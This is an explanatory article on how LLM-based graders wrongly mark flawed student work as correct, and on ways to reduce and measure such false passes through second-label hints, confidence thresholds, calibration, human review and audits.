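Even strong students can miss errors in feedback. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) describes a trial in the German Physics Olympiad for secondary school students. GPT-4o commented on each solution, the student revised it, and GPT-4o commented again. Researchers found errors in the feedback in 13 of 64 cases, but only two students mentioned an error in their written remarks, and at least one of them was objecting to correct work being marked wrong. On the most popular problem, students rated the correctness of faulty feedback at 4.0 out of 5 and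 sound feedback at 4.3. With only 36 ratings, that difference could be due to chance. The trial didn't measure learning.

In one randomized experiment, however, learners whose feedback always contained errors still improved significantly, and by more than learners who got no feedback. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, gave 252 learners AI-written feedback on 12 mathematics problems. Depending on the group, the feedback contained errors every time, half the time or never, and a fourth group got none. The learners whose feedback always contained errors also spent longer on the task and reported more confusion, which suggests that they noticed the errors and worked things out for themselves.

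This fits the finding that a false pass does little harm once the student spots it, but it offers limited reassurance about graders' mistakes. Students soon notice feedback that is wrong every time, whereas a typical grader is right often enough that students trust it. The group that saw errors half the time is closer to a typical grader's students, and the researchers report no significant improvement for that group. The errors were also in the explanations, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the only mistake is a "correct" verdict.

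Making students generally more suspicious may not be enough. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Students can't work out which replies to check from a warning that appears on all of them. The researchers conclude that such signals need to be more credible, and that designers need to keep learners engaged in learning even when they stop relying on the chatbot.

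## Using the second most likely label as a fallback

Students rarely discover a false pass on their own, so the feedback has to give them a reason to look again. One way to do this is to write feedback that covers both the label the grader rates most likely and the one it rates second. If an essay with a direction error gets "correct" as its first label and "direction" as its second, the student still reads a hint about direction. Lee and colleagues added a second label to the Purdue system to reduce the risk from false passes.

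When the grader's most likely label is "correct", the second most likely is always an error type, so every false pass comes with a specific guess about the error. The method's value depends mainly on how often that guess is right.

### The wording of the Purdue prompt

The prompt tells the model to take both labels into account if they differ. The second most likely label differs from the first by definition, so this condition should hold for every essay. The condition matters only if the model gives the same label twice. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller models occasionally did this on other tasks.

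For an essay labelled "correct", the instruction to consider both labels conflicts with the one that allows a general message, and the prompt doesn't set a priority between them. The model could write, "Good reasoning, but check which way the force points," or it could list several common mistakes, including direction. The specific message is a better hint for a student who has made a direction error.

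The rule also applies when the first label is an error and the second is "correct". The model may then soften the message, for example by telling the student that the strategy looks sound but the direction is worth a quick check. This suits a false fail, because the student has nothing to fix, but a student whose essay is flawed could take it as permission to move on. A rule meant to limit the harm from false passes could therefore weaken feedback on flaws that the grader caught. Lee and colleagues don't report how often this combination of labels occurred.

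### What the published scores mean

Asking for a second label raised the language model's scores considerably.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy, one label | Accuracy, with second label | Macro F1, one label | Macro F1, with second label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 21.0% | 37.0% | 12.7 | 28.3 |
| Three per label (few-shot) | 42.4% | 60.6% | 33.5 | 54.2 |

Lee and colleagues don't explain how they scored an essay with two labels. They may have counted a match on either label as right. If so, the task became much easier, because two different random guesses among four labels include the right one 50% of the time, compared with 25% for one guess. The few-shot model beat chance by 17 percentage points with one label but would have beaten it by only 11 with two. The zero-shot model's 37% with two labels would be well below chance.

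This reading also suggests that when the few-shot model's first label was wrong, its second label was about as accurate as a random pick from the other three. The first label was wrong for 57.6% of essays, and the second label added 18.2 percentage points, so the second was right in about 32% of those cases (18.2 / 57.6). A random pick would be right 33% of the time.

This estimate is rough, and it assumes that the model's first labels were the same in both tests. The two accuracy figures correspond to 42 and 60 correct answers out of 99. With so few essays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 45%. The second label may have been somewhat better than a random guess, but the published scores provide no evidence that it was.

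The other possibility is that only the first label counted, and asking for a second made the first far more accurate. Although DeepSeek-R1 writes the first label before the second, it reasons before it answers, and the request may lead it to compare several labels. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites evidence that asking a model for several guesses with probabilities makes its stated confidence more realistic, which is different from making its first guess more accurate. A gain of 18 points would also be very large for such a small change. The first reading seems more likely, especially as Lee and colleagues credit the gain to an "expanded label space".

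Gains of this size are common when a model can give more than one label. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, had GPT-3.5 classify short texts, such as questions sorted by what they ask about. When they asked for every label that might apply instead of one, the answer included the true label 14 to 27 percentage points more often on three datasets. They also measured how many labels the model ruled out, since a model that lists every label will always include the right one. The Purdue scores need a similar adjustment.

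Lee and colleagues report no group of students who used the system without the second label, so the strong quiz results in spring 2026 can't show whether the second label helped. If the researchers kept the second labels, they could at least count how often a student who chose a wrong option had received "correct" as the first label and the matching error as the second.

### Ranked guesses about mathematical misconceptions

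Better evidence on second guesses comes from school mathematics, where researchers often score ranked lists of labels. *Detecting Math Misconceptions* (Rittle-Johnson, Adler and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 52,463 explanations for answers to 15 Eedi questions. About 27% of the explanations were computer-written paraphrases of real ones. Experts defined two to four common errors for each question. One of these errors is the rule described earlier of ignoring signs when subtracting negative numbers. Human raters marked each explanation as correct, as one of the named errors or as neither.

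More than 1,850 teams used this data in a 2025 competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. The Learning Agency's *Case Study* (2025) explains that a program could make three ranked guesses for each explanation. It earned 1 point if the first was right, 0.5 if the second was and 0.33 if the third was. The best programs had an average score, called MAP@3, above 0.948. A score of 0.948 means the first guess was right between 90% and 95% of the time.

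Like accuracy, MAP@3 doesn't distinguish false passes from other mistakes. A false pass with the true error in second place earns half a point, and so does a false fail with "correct" in second place.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions*, report both accuracy and MAP@3 for several models. Together, these figures limit how often the second guess can have been right. If *a* is accuracy, and *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the shares of responses whose true label came second and third, then:

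MAP@3 = a + r₂/2 + r₃/3

GPT-5's accuracy on the competition data was 0.7225, and its MAP@3 was 0.8137. Its *r*₂ can therefore be no more than 2 × (0.8137 − 0.7225), or about 0.18, which it would reach only if the third guess was never right. This means the second guess was right for at most 66% of the responses that the model first got wrong.

The table shows the same calculation for Qwen-3-4B, a small model that the researchers trained on this kind of data. It also includes an algebra benchmark with 55 possible misconceptions, where the models saw only the student's final answer. The Purdue row assumes that a match on either label counted.

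| Task | Model | First label right | Second label right when first was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue essays | DeepSeek-R1, few-shot | 42% | About 32% |
| Competition data | GPT-5 | 72% | At most 66% |
| Competition data | Qwen-3-4B, trained | 92% | 90–97% |
| Algebra benchmark | GPT-5 | 68% | At most 39% |
| Algebra benchmark | Qwen-3-4B, trained | 84% | At most 40% |

The trained model's second guesses were very accurate on the competition data, where training and testing used the same 15 questions and each question had only a few possible labels. They were right much less often on the algebra benchmark, which had many more possible misconceptions and less evidence about each student. That benchmark has only 220 items, so its figures are less certain. A second label is therefore most useful when a grader has seen many answers to the same question.

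Longer lists of guesses can produce good scores without helping students. According to *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025), an earlier Eedi contest scored up to 25 ranked guesses from a catalogue of 2,587 misconceptions. A teacher could use such a ranking to search the catalogue, but 25 hints would be of little use to a student.

### How well language models rank their own alternatives

When a language model writes a second label, that label may not be the one that was second most likely when it wrote the first. Ma and colleagues studied how Llama 3 models write several labels in a row. At each step, the larger and further-trained models usually gave nearly all the probability to a single label. On a set of tweets labelled by emotion, the second label written differed from the second most likely label at the first step in 48–69% of cases, depending on the model. The second label was also less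 accurate than the first.

In those tasks, a text could have several correct labels, so the second label was used in addition to the first, not as a fallback. Even so, a developer can take the second label from either the model's probabilities or its written answer, and the two often disagree. The Purdue system used the written answer.

The probabilities can contain useful information that the answer leaves out. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) examined wrong answers from four small models. For three of the models, 52–60% of these were "near misses", meaning that the model picked the right answer when the same question was multiple choice. For the smallest model, only 6% were. The right answer was typically a close runner-up in the model's internal scores, but the model's confidence in its reply didn't show this.

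Reasoning models can also have trouble recovering from a wrong first solution. *FoE* (2026) found that when a model's first solution to a problem was wrong, 75–83% of its later solutions were wrong too. Choosing another label is easier than solving a problem again, since only three of the four labels remain. But a model that has misread an essay may well base both its first and second choices of label on the same misreading.

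A second model could supply the second label instead. Kotte (2026), in *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong*, tested this idea on programs that label words in a sentence, using second opinions to rank outputs by how likely they were to be wrong. For one kind of program, the best second opinion from the same network reduced the ranking error by 8.0%, a separately trained copy reduced it by 13.4%, and a different type of model reduced it by 16.3%.

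The most useful partner was usually the program that was most often right where the first was wrong, not necessarily the most accurate overall. Kotte needed only about 100 labelled errors to choose a partner this way. A school could try the same with about 100 false passes, checking which other model identifies the most flaws in them.

A cheaper option is to prompt the model, after a "correct" verdict, to assume that the essay is flawed and identify the most likely error. *Hearsay or Fact?* describes a similar technique that made people's estimates more accurate. They assumed their first estimate was wrong, made a second and averaged the two. Nobody seems to have tested this prompt on a grader of student essays.

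### Useful and unnecessary hints

Suppose students submit 1,000 flawed essays and 1,000 sound ones. The grader marks 200 of the flawed essays and 900 of the sound ones correct, and each of these essays gets a hint based on the second most likely label.

If the second label matches the true error in 60% of the false passes, 120 students get the right hint and 80 get a hint about a different error. Picking one of three error types at random would give about 67 students the right hint, 53 fewer. If second labels are as weak as the Purdue scores suggest, only about 63 students would get the right hint, slightly fewer than with random picks.

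Wrong hints are less of a problem with the Purdue labels, however, because those labels overlap. A hint about both position and direction also helps a student who made only one of those mistakes. If the three error types are equally common, even a random hint will cover at least one of the student's mistakes in about 156 of the 200 cases.

The 900 students with sound essays also get a hint, but it describes a mistake they didn't make. Most lose only the time it takes to read the hint, but a few may replace good reasoning with bad. If half of the 120 students who get the right hint fix their essays, 60 essays improve. That gain would disappear if 60 of the 900 sound essays (6.7%) got worse.

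The balance is less favourable on an easy assignment. In the invented class with the easier assignment, described at the start, the grader passed 20 flawed essays and 810 sound ones. With the same assumptions, 12 students would get the right hint and six would repair their essays. If the hints led students to damage just 1% of the sound essays, the harm would outweigh that gain. Second-label hints therefore make more sense on questions that many students get wrong.

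It may also be optimistic to assume that half of the students repair their essays. Programming students spent less time on feedback after a false pass, so a hint that follows praise may get little attention. And if a "correct" verdict ends the question, as it did in the programming exams, the student can't act on the hint.

### When to use the second label

A system can use the second most likely label for every essay, only after a "correct" verdict, or only when the top two labels are close in probability. To compare these rules, suppose the grader also catches the other 800 flawed essays, naming the right error in 560 and the wrong one in 240, and wrongly fails the other 100 sound essays. Suppose also that the second label is right for 60% of the essays with a wrong first label, and that the two labels are close for half of those essays and for a fifth of the essays with a right first label.

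| Result | Every essay | Only after "correct" | Only when close |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passes that get the right hint | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| Essays given the wrong error type that also get the right hint | 144 | 0 | 72 |
| Wrongly failed sound essays that get a softer message | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Sound essays that pass but get an unnecessary hint | 900 | 900 | 180 |
| Correctly diagnosed flaws with a less focused message | 560 | 0 | 112 |

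Using the second label for every essay, as the Purdue prompt does, gives the most students a useful hint, but it also complicates 560 messages that were already right. Using it only after a "correct" verdict avoids this and helps just as many students with false passes, so it is the better choice if false passes are the main concern.

The closeness rule avoids most of the unnecessary hints. It gives three unnecessary hints for every false pass that gets the right hint, compared with seven and a half under the other rules. But it misses half of the false passes that the other rules would help.

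Those results depend on the top two labels being close in probability more often when the verdict is wrong, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they were about as confident in their own answer as in the right one, which suggests that a small gap is a useful warning. But if a model gives nearly all the probability to one label, as many of the Llama models did, small gaps will be rare.

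This rule wouldn't work directly with the Purdue prompt, because the model gives a confidence score only for its first label. A prompt could instead tell the model to give other labels only if it is unsure. Xia and colleagues tested such a prompt, and with it, too, the model's answers included the true label more often than when it was told to give a single label.

The gap between the labels also isn't the best measure of whether a hint about the second label will be right. Suppose a grader gives one essay a 60% chance of being correct and a 40% chance of having a direction error, and gives another a 40% chance of being correct and a 20% chance of each of the three errors. The gap is 20 points for both essays, but a hint about the second label is twice as likely to be right for the first.

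*Classification Under Ambiguity* (Lorieul, Joly and Shasha, 2021) shows that it is better to include every label whose probability is above a fixed threshold. If the probabilities are accurate, no other rule with the same average number of labels includes the true one more often. The advantage also held in the paper's tests on images, which used estimated probabilities. The threshold can also account for harm. If mentioning an error does a tenth as much harm as leaving out the true one, the message should mention any error with a probability above 10%.

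### Sets of possible labels

Conformal prediction is a way to choose such a threshold from marked examples. *Beyond the Score* (2025) applies it to essay scores. The researchers set aside some marked essays and find a threshold that includes the true score for about 90% of them. For each new essay, the program returns every score that meets the threshold. This set contains the true score at least 90% of the time, as long as the new essays resemble the marked ones.

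The set is small when the model is confident and larger when it isn't. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) explains that well-designed sets are smaller on average than fixed-size lists that contain the true label equally often. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023) found that when the set for a multiple-choice question had only one label, the model's answer was considerably more accurate than its first guesses were overall.

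In *Probe Before You Preach*, Xu and Yu (2026) propose using these sets to diagnose algebra misconceptions. A student who says that (−2)² is −4 may have squared 2 and then put the minus sign back, multiplied −2 by 2, or made a careless slip. No grader can tell from the answer alone which of these happened, and reasoning for longer doesn't help because it adds no new information about the student. In their proposal, a set with one label leads to a tentative diagnosis, a larger set to a follow-up question, and an empty set to a request for more information or a teacher's help. They haven't yet reported how well this method diagnoses students' errors or whether it improves learning.

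A 90% guarantee of this kind is an average over all the work, so it doesn't limit the false-pass rate. If 90% of the essays were sound, a program that marked everything correct would meet the guarantee, just as it would score 90% on accuracy. Xu and Yu set a separate threshold for each area of the curriculum, but the same problem can arise within an area.

A developer could instead choose the threshold using only flawed essays, so that the set contains the true error for at least 90% of them. More students with sound essays would then get unnecessary hints. The developer would also need enough marked examples of flawed work, and the kinds of flaws that graders miss most often can be rare. Hidden misconceptions, for example, made up less than 2% of the Eedi responses that Imran and Bulathwela studied.

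## Confidence thresholds, human review and audits

To reduce false passes, a system can tell students their work is correct only when the grader is confident enough, and send doubtful cases to a person. The confidence required depends on how bad a false pass is compared with a false fail.

### When to announce "correct"

Let *p* be the probability that a piece of work is sound, *Cp* the cost of a false pass and *Cf* the cost of a false fail. Announcing "correct" is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *Cp*. Announcing an error has an expected cost of *p* × *Cf*. The first is cheaper when:

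(1 − p) × Cp < p × Cf

Rearranging gives:

p > Cp / (Cp + Cf)

The threshold is 0.5 if a false pass and a false fail are equally bad. It rises to 0.8 if a false pass is four times as bad as a false fail, and drops to 0.2 if the reverse is true.

A grader that reports its most likely label can mark work correct when its confidence is below even the 0.5 threshold. In the earlier example, an essay has a 40% chance of being correct and a 20% chance of each of three errors, so the grader labels it "correct" although it is probably flawed.

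The system can also send work to a person. Suppose a review costs *Ch* and the reviewer is always right. The system should then announce "correct" only if (1 − *p*) × *Cp* is below *Ch*, and announce an error only if *p* × *Cf* is below *Ch*. With costs of 4 for a false pass, 1 for a false fail and 0.4 for a review, it would pass work with *p* above 0.9, fail work with *p* below 0.4 and send everything in between to a person. If a review cost more than 0.8, the system would never use one.

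### The dispute over costs

People who grade exams usually consider a false fail worse than a false pass. Grabowski (2026), in *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading*, calls a lost point "the harmful error" and a false pass "at worst, lenient". *Towards Trustworthy AutoGrading of Short, Multi-lingual, Multi-type Answers* (2022) applies the same priority. The teacher sets a limit, which can be zero, on how many correct answers the program may fail, and the program grades as many answers as it can within that limit. The paper notes that rates of wrongful failing below 10% have already led to lawsuits.

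Grabowski's results show a possible downside of this priority. The exams asked students to write each answer as a single capital letter, and AI models read the handwriting. Telling a model which letters were correct made it more likely to read a messy but correct letter properly. It also made some models misread a wrong letter as the correct one.

| Model | False fails, without and with the hint | False passes, without and with the hint |
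|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 52 → 14 | 1 → 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 144 → 27 | 5 → 80 |
| Grok-4.3 | 239 → 39 | 1 → 193 |

With the hint, Grok passed about 26% of the wrong answers. Grabowski chose Gemini, which kept both kinds of error low, and considered a second check to catch its false passes. He decided against it because such errors were rare and favoured the student, a sensible choice for an exam.

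Li and colleagues give the opposite advice for courses that aim at mastery, as described earlier. A revision loop often has no marks at stake, so a false fail mainly makes the student do an unnecessary revision, while a false pass ends the help. But their experiment doesn't settle how the harm of a false pass compares with that of a false fail. Measured by the drop in later success, a false pass was about twice as harmful in the interviews and only two-thirds as harmful in the surveys, which implies thresholds of about 0.67 and 0.4. Nobody has measured a ratio of 4 to 1, so choosing it is a judgement about what the course is for.

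Many courses use assignments for both marks and learning, and they can set a separate threshold for each. A system could award credit whenever *p* is above 0.2 but tell students their work is correct only when *p* is above 0.8. A student whose essay has a *p* of 0.6 would then get the credit without being told that the reasoning was sound. The system would have to show the credit later, though, because a full mark on the screen also tells students that their work is correct.

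### Filters that protect marks but not learning

A filter can seem cautious and still let every false pass through. In the earlier invented class of 1,000 essays, half are flawed, and the grader makes 100 false passes and 50 false fails. We assume here that people check either all the error verdicts or all the "correct" ones, and that they never make mistakes.

| | No review | People check error verdicts | People check "correct" verdicts |
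|---|---|---|---|
| Essays that people read | 0 | 450 | 550 |
| False fails left | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| False passes left | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% | 95% |

Checking error verdicts makes the system more accurate and removes every unfair rejection, but the false-pass rate stays at 20%.

Kortemeyer and colleagues used a filter of this kind on their calculus exam. Any item that the AI scored below a cut-off went to a person, and only the rest could be accepted automatically. They chose this direction because earlier evidence suggested that AI graders tend to grade too harshly. The AI rarely gave partial credit, so in practice any cut-off above zero sent everything it had marked wrong to a person. With one strict setting, people had to grade about 70% of the items.

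A second test in the same filter could catch some false passes. It estimates each student's ability and each item's difficulty, predicts how likely the student is to get the item right, and flags any AI score that is far from the prediction. If a weak student gets full marks on a hard item, a person reviews the score. But if the AI marks a strong student's wrong answer to an easy item correct, the score matches the prediction and isn't flagged. The estimates also come from the AI's own scores, so a student whom the AI consistently overmarks appears more able, which brings each undeserved pass closer to the prediction.

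The usual measures of agreement between AI and human graders can be high even when the AI wrongly marks many answers correct. One such measure, R², is the share of the variation in one set of marks that can be explained by a straight line based on the other set. *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) gives an example in which the system keeps only the items that the AI marked correct. If human graders would have accepted exactly half of those items on every exam, R² would be 1, its maximum, even though half of the passes were wrong. The slope of the line would reveal the error, because the AI's totals would be twice the human totals.

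### Selective grading and calibration

Selective grading lets the grader decide only the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a person. Unlike the filter above, it can hold back doubtful "correct" verdicts as well as doubtful reports of errors. It works only if confidence is higher when the verdict is right. The cost rule has a stricter requirement: the grader must be calibrated. For example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be right.

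Developers often calibrate a model by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. They choose the temperature that best fits a set of answers that people have marked. With two possible verdicts and a temperature of 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%. The verdict doesn't change, because scaling keeps the possible verdicts in the same order.

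Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods in *CHiL(L)Grader*. Their system accepts a mark if its calibrated confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends the answer to a teacher, then retrains on the teacher's corrections. They report that it graded 35–65% of answers automatically at expert level, which they define as an agreement of at least 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect and larger disagreements lower the score more.

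The detailed results are less even. In the final test on a university data mining course, the system accepted 35% of the answers. Agreement was 0.88 on those and 0.54 on the answers it sent to the teacher, which is a clear separation, but the system accepted only 46 answers. On engineering questions, agreement was 0.84 when the system accepted 45% of answers, and only 0.67 when it accepted 90%. On primary-school science questions it hadn't seen before, its best result was 0.76, below the target. The "teacher" in these tests was also a simulation that supplied the existing marks, so the results don't account for fatigue or new mistakes by a real teacher.

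A grader can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident when it marks work correct. Suppose a grader gives 200 verdicts with 80% confidence, 100 of them "correct" and 100 of them "error", and 70 of the "correct" verdicts and 90 of the "error" verdicts are right. Overall, 160 of the 200 verdicts are right, which matches the stated 80%, but only 70% of the "correct" verdicts are. Developers who worry about false passes should therefore check calibration separately for "correct" verdicts.

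The source of the confidence score also matters. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, compared three sources on about 4,100 school science answers, all graded by the same open-weight OpenAI model. The sources were the confidence rating the model gave when prompted, the probability it assigned to its chosen label, and how often it repeated its verdict over several runs. The researchers also built a hybrid score from all three, the length of the answer, and a measure of how much human marks varied among similar answers. They then calibrated each score in the same way.

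| Source of confidence | Average calibration error | Largest calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement | 5.1 points | 25.9 points |
| Probability of the label | 9.6 points | 22.1 points |
| Agreement between runs | 2.9 points | 27.9 points |
| Hybrid | 4.4 points | 10.0 points |

Agreement between runs had the smallest average error but the largest error at its worst point. If that point were near the threshold, a verdict with a reported confidence of 80% might be right only about half the time. The label's probability had the largest average error. Cong and colleagues think this is because the model has already settled on a verdict by the time it writes the label, so the probability mostly reflects how fixed that choice is.

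With the hybrid, sending the least certain 40% of answers to people raised accuracy on the rest from about 70% to 90%. That still leaves about 250 wrong verdicts among the roughly 2,460 accepted answers, and Cong and colleagues don't report how many were false passes. Their hybrid score is useful for a revision loop because it estimates the probability that the student's answer is correct. This is the *p* in the cost rule, so a teacher could apply a threshold of 0.8 directly to the score.

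Newer models make the review workload look more manageable. Kortemeyer had GPT-6 Astra mark 252 handwritten thermodynamics exams from ETH Zurich and flag parts that a person should review, for reasons such as illegible writing, conflicting final answers or an unclear marking rule. For the 62.8% of scoring decisions the model left unflagged, R² with the teaching assistants' marks was 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the whole exam. A 2024 system had an R² of 0.46 on the same exam.

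The AI's marks for the unflagged work still averaged more than one mark above the assistants'. Nobody re-marked the exams to check which marks were right, so the difference may not be due to false passes. But the reasons for flagging mostly concern work that is hard to read or hard to fit to the rules, so few would apply to a neatly written solution that contains a mistaken idea.

### What confidence can't reveal

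Running the grader several times catches only the mistakes that it makes some of the time. In the earlier example of 1,000 flaws, the grader always passes 100 and passes each of another 300 one time in three, so a single run passes about 200. If the system instead runs the grader five times and announces "correct" only when all five runs agree, about one of the 300 still gets through, and the number of false passes falls to about 101. That is a real gain for little effort, but all five runs agree on every remaining false pass, and the grader would pass 100 of them no matter how many more times it ran.

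The 2024 system for the thermodynamics exam had this weakness. It marked each of the 252 exams ten times and accepted 212, mainly because their scores varied little between runs, but R² rose only from 0.46 to 0.49. A separate program had transcribed the handwriting first, so any line it misread was wrong in all ten runs. Kortemeyer concludes that none of the confidence measures used on this exam over the years is a calibrated probability that a mark is correct.

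An AI grader can also give a full mark with high confidence when the student hasn't earned it. *CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a conference next February, describes a grader that gave such a mark with maximum confidence when it hadn't been adapted enough to the course. In the paper's main test, the adapted system sent 29 of 180 exam answers to the teacher, including 9 of the 12 that it had misjudged by two marks or more. The other three went through as confident decisions. A stricter threshold caught 11 of the 12 but sent the teacher 53 answers.

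They also found that calibration doesn't carry over reliably from one year to the next. A temperature fitted to earlier editions of the course made the grader overconfident on the new exam. They therefore had the teacher's marks for part of the new exam available before the system graded the rest.

Calibration also depends on the labels developers use. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, researchers chose between ways of calculating confidence using labels that wrongly rejected 42% of correct answers. At a threshold of 0.8, the methods they chose accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 than the model's raw confidence did, and rejected only 8 more wrong ones. The effect was much smaller on new questions. By the same logic, labels that are too generous would favour a method that is too confident. This is a risk for any system that takes its labels from the option a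 student chose, as the Purdue system does, because work that hides a misconception is then labelled sound, and confidence in it looks justified.

### Whether human reviewers catch the mistakes

All these designs assume that the final human reviewer judges the work correctly. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this assumption with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's work with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the suggestion was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so the suggestion was too generous. The researchers also randomly varied whether the suggestion was attributed to an AI system or a colleague. A list beside the work showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily calculate the right grade.

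| Suggested grade | Average distance from the right grade, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Goulas and colleagues estimate that teachers under-corrected harsh grades 22% more when they thought the grades came from an AI rather than a colleague, after adjusting for subject and region. For generous grades, the supposed source made no clear difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

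*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that teachers corrected generous grades "equally well" whichever source they believed the grades came from, but they didn't correct them well. The suggested grade of 5 was three marks too high, and teachers' grades were still almost two marks off on average, even with the right answers marked for them. They were further off than when the suggested grade was too harsh. No group graded the same work without a suggestion, so some of the error may come from ordinary kindness towards weak work rather than from the suggestion. Either way, a reviewer who sees a false pass may well leave much of the error uncorrected.

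Teachers may catch more or fewer errors in real reviewing than in this test. They usually have less time and no list of right and wrong answers, which should make errors harder to catch. But they may also know the student and care more about the result than they would in a survey.

Human graders also vary without AI influence. *SimGrade* (2024) describes a grading system that gave every grader working on a problem the same submissions, which an expert had already marked. The graders' typical error was 7.5 percentage points per problem. Their errors went in both directions about equally, so as a group they were neither harsh nor generous.

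The best evidence for human involvement is the economics trial described at the start, *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*. For each criterion, its software highlighted the relevant sentences and showed the AI's judgement to a teaching assistant, who could reverse it with one click. This switched the comment between praise and criticism. The student's feedback box stayed empty until the teaching assistant added something, so no AI comment could reach a student by default.

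Students whose assistants used the software revised better by half a standard deviation, about enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 70th percentile. Assistants said the suggestions helped them find mistakes they had overlooked. But on a test after the revision, the two groups scored about the same. The test was optional, and one writing assignment may be too little to change a test score much.

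The trial doesn't show how many of the AI's false passes the assistants reversed. It also needed 11 trained assistants for 354 students. A course with that many staff can have someone check every verdict. In a larger course, staff can read only a fraction of the work, and a student in a 40-minute quiz can't wait for them. In the meantime, the system should show the student something other than "correct", which could be a follow-up question.

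### Auditing the passes

Confidence scores and reviewers both miss errors, so a course needs a way to find out how many false passes remain. Student complaints won't reveal that number. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports cases in which the AI gave points for completely wrong solutions, and notes that students rarely complain about such points. Grabowski's system asks students to reply only if a correction would hurt their grade.

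An audit instead takes a random sample of the work that the grader marked correct, and a person marks it again. Suppose the auditor checks *n* passes and finds no errors. If the true share of wrong passes is *q*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives approximately:

q = 3 / n

If an auditor checks *n* answers that the grader marked correct and finds none wrong, the share of such answers that are wrong is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. That limit is about 10% for 30 answers, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300. If the auditor finds one wrong answer, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and with two it is about 6.3/*n*.

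A small audit is likely to catch a false pass when false passes are common, but may miss them when they are rare. In the invented class where 18% of the passes were wrong, a sample of 20 passes would contain at least one false pass 98% of the time. In the easier class, where 2.4% were wrong, it would contain one only about 39% of the time.

A teacher can judge how far to trust a "correct" verdict by auditing the essays that received it. This audit doesn't measure the false-pass rate, because most of the flawed work is usually among the essays that the grader failed. To estimate that rate, the auditor has to sample the failed essays too.

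The grader's false-pass rate is 20% in both invented classes, but an auditor who sampled only the passes would think the grader far better on the easier assignment. Sampling the error verdicts as well would show that the rates are equal, with about 400 flaws caught and 100 false passes on the harder assignment, and 80 caught and 20 false passes on the easier one.

Even an audit that finds no errors could mislead. If the auditor checked 100 of the 830 passes on the easier assignment and all were correct, up to 3% of the 830, or about 25 essays, could still have been wrongly passed. Since the grader caught 80 flawed essays, its false-pass rate (the share of flawed essays it passed) could be as high as 24%.

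Auditors should mark the work without seeing the AI's verdict, because the Greek teachers ended up far from the right grade after seeing a wrong one. Mixing passed and failed work helps, because auditors then can't guess the verdict from the pile they are given.

A purely random sample wastes effort if most passes are obviously fine. Auditors can sample suspicious groups more heavily, such as passes on a fourth or fifth draft, and then weight the results to correct for it. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* used a similar method to test its own grader on 998 answers. People labeled all 167 answers on which the grader disagreed with at least one of three other AI graders, plus a random 233 of the remaining 831. Each answer in the second group then counted about 3.6 times, because it stood for that many answers. Auditors still need to sample the unsuspicious group, because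 the errors that every grader makes will be in it.

An audit can also help the students whose work is sampled. When the staff of the programming course regraded accepted answers, they reasonably left the points unchanged, but they could still have written to the students whose answers were wrong.

### Planted essays and later answers

Teachers can also measure the false-pass rate by submitting essays they know are flawed. *SimGrade* did the same for human graders, using expert-marked submissions. If a grader passes 20 of 100 planted essays, its false-pass rate on that kind of essay is probably between 13% and 29%. Teachers can rerun the set whenever the provider changes the model or someone edits the prompt. Planted essays can test human reviewers too, if the reviewers don't know which ones are planted.

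The weakness of planted flaws is that they may be easier to spot than real ones. The voice tutor for Scratch missed far fewer errors when a researcher described them in a pilot than when children talked to it in class. False passes found in earlier audits make better test material than flaws a teacher invents, because a grader has already missed the errors in them. A test set made only of false passes would exaggerate the false-pass rate, so it should also include ordinary flawed essays.

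The other check is to give students who received a "correct" verdict another question that needs the same idea. Suppose audited work shows that students with sound essays get this later question right 90% of the time, and students with false passes 30% of the time. If 78% of all students with a "correct" verdict get it right, the share of false passes is (90 − 78) / (90 − 30), or 20%. This check uses data from the whole class and needs little extra marking, but it is less direct than an audit. Some students will have learned the idea in between, and others will make mistakes on a question they understand.

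The later question must also be one that a student with the misconception would get wrong. The faulty rule for negative numbers described earlier (take the smaller number from the larger, then put a minus sign in front) gives the right answer to both (−8) − (−5) and (−9) − (−2). Only a question such as (−5) − (−8) would reveal the false pass.

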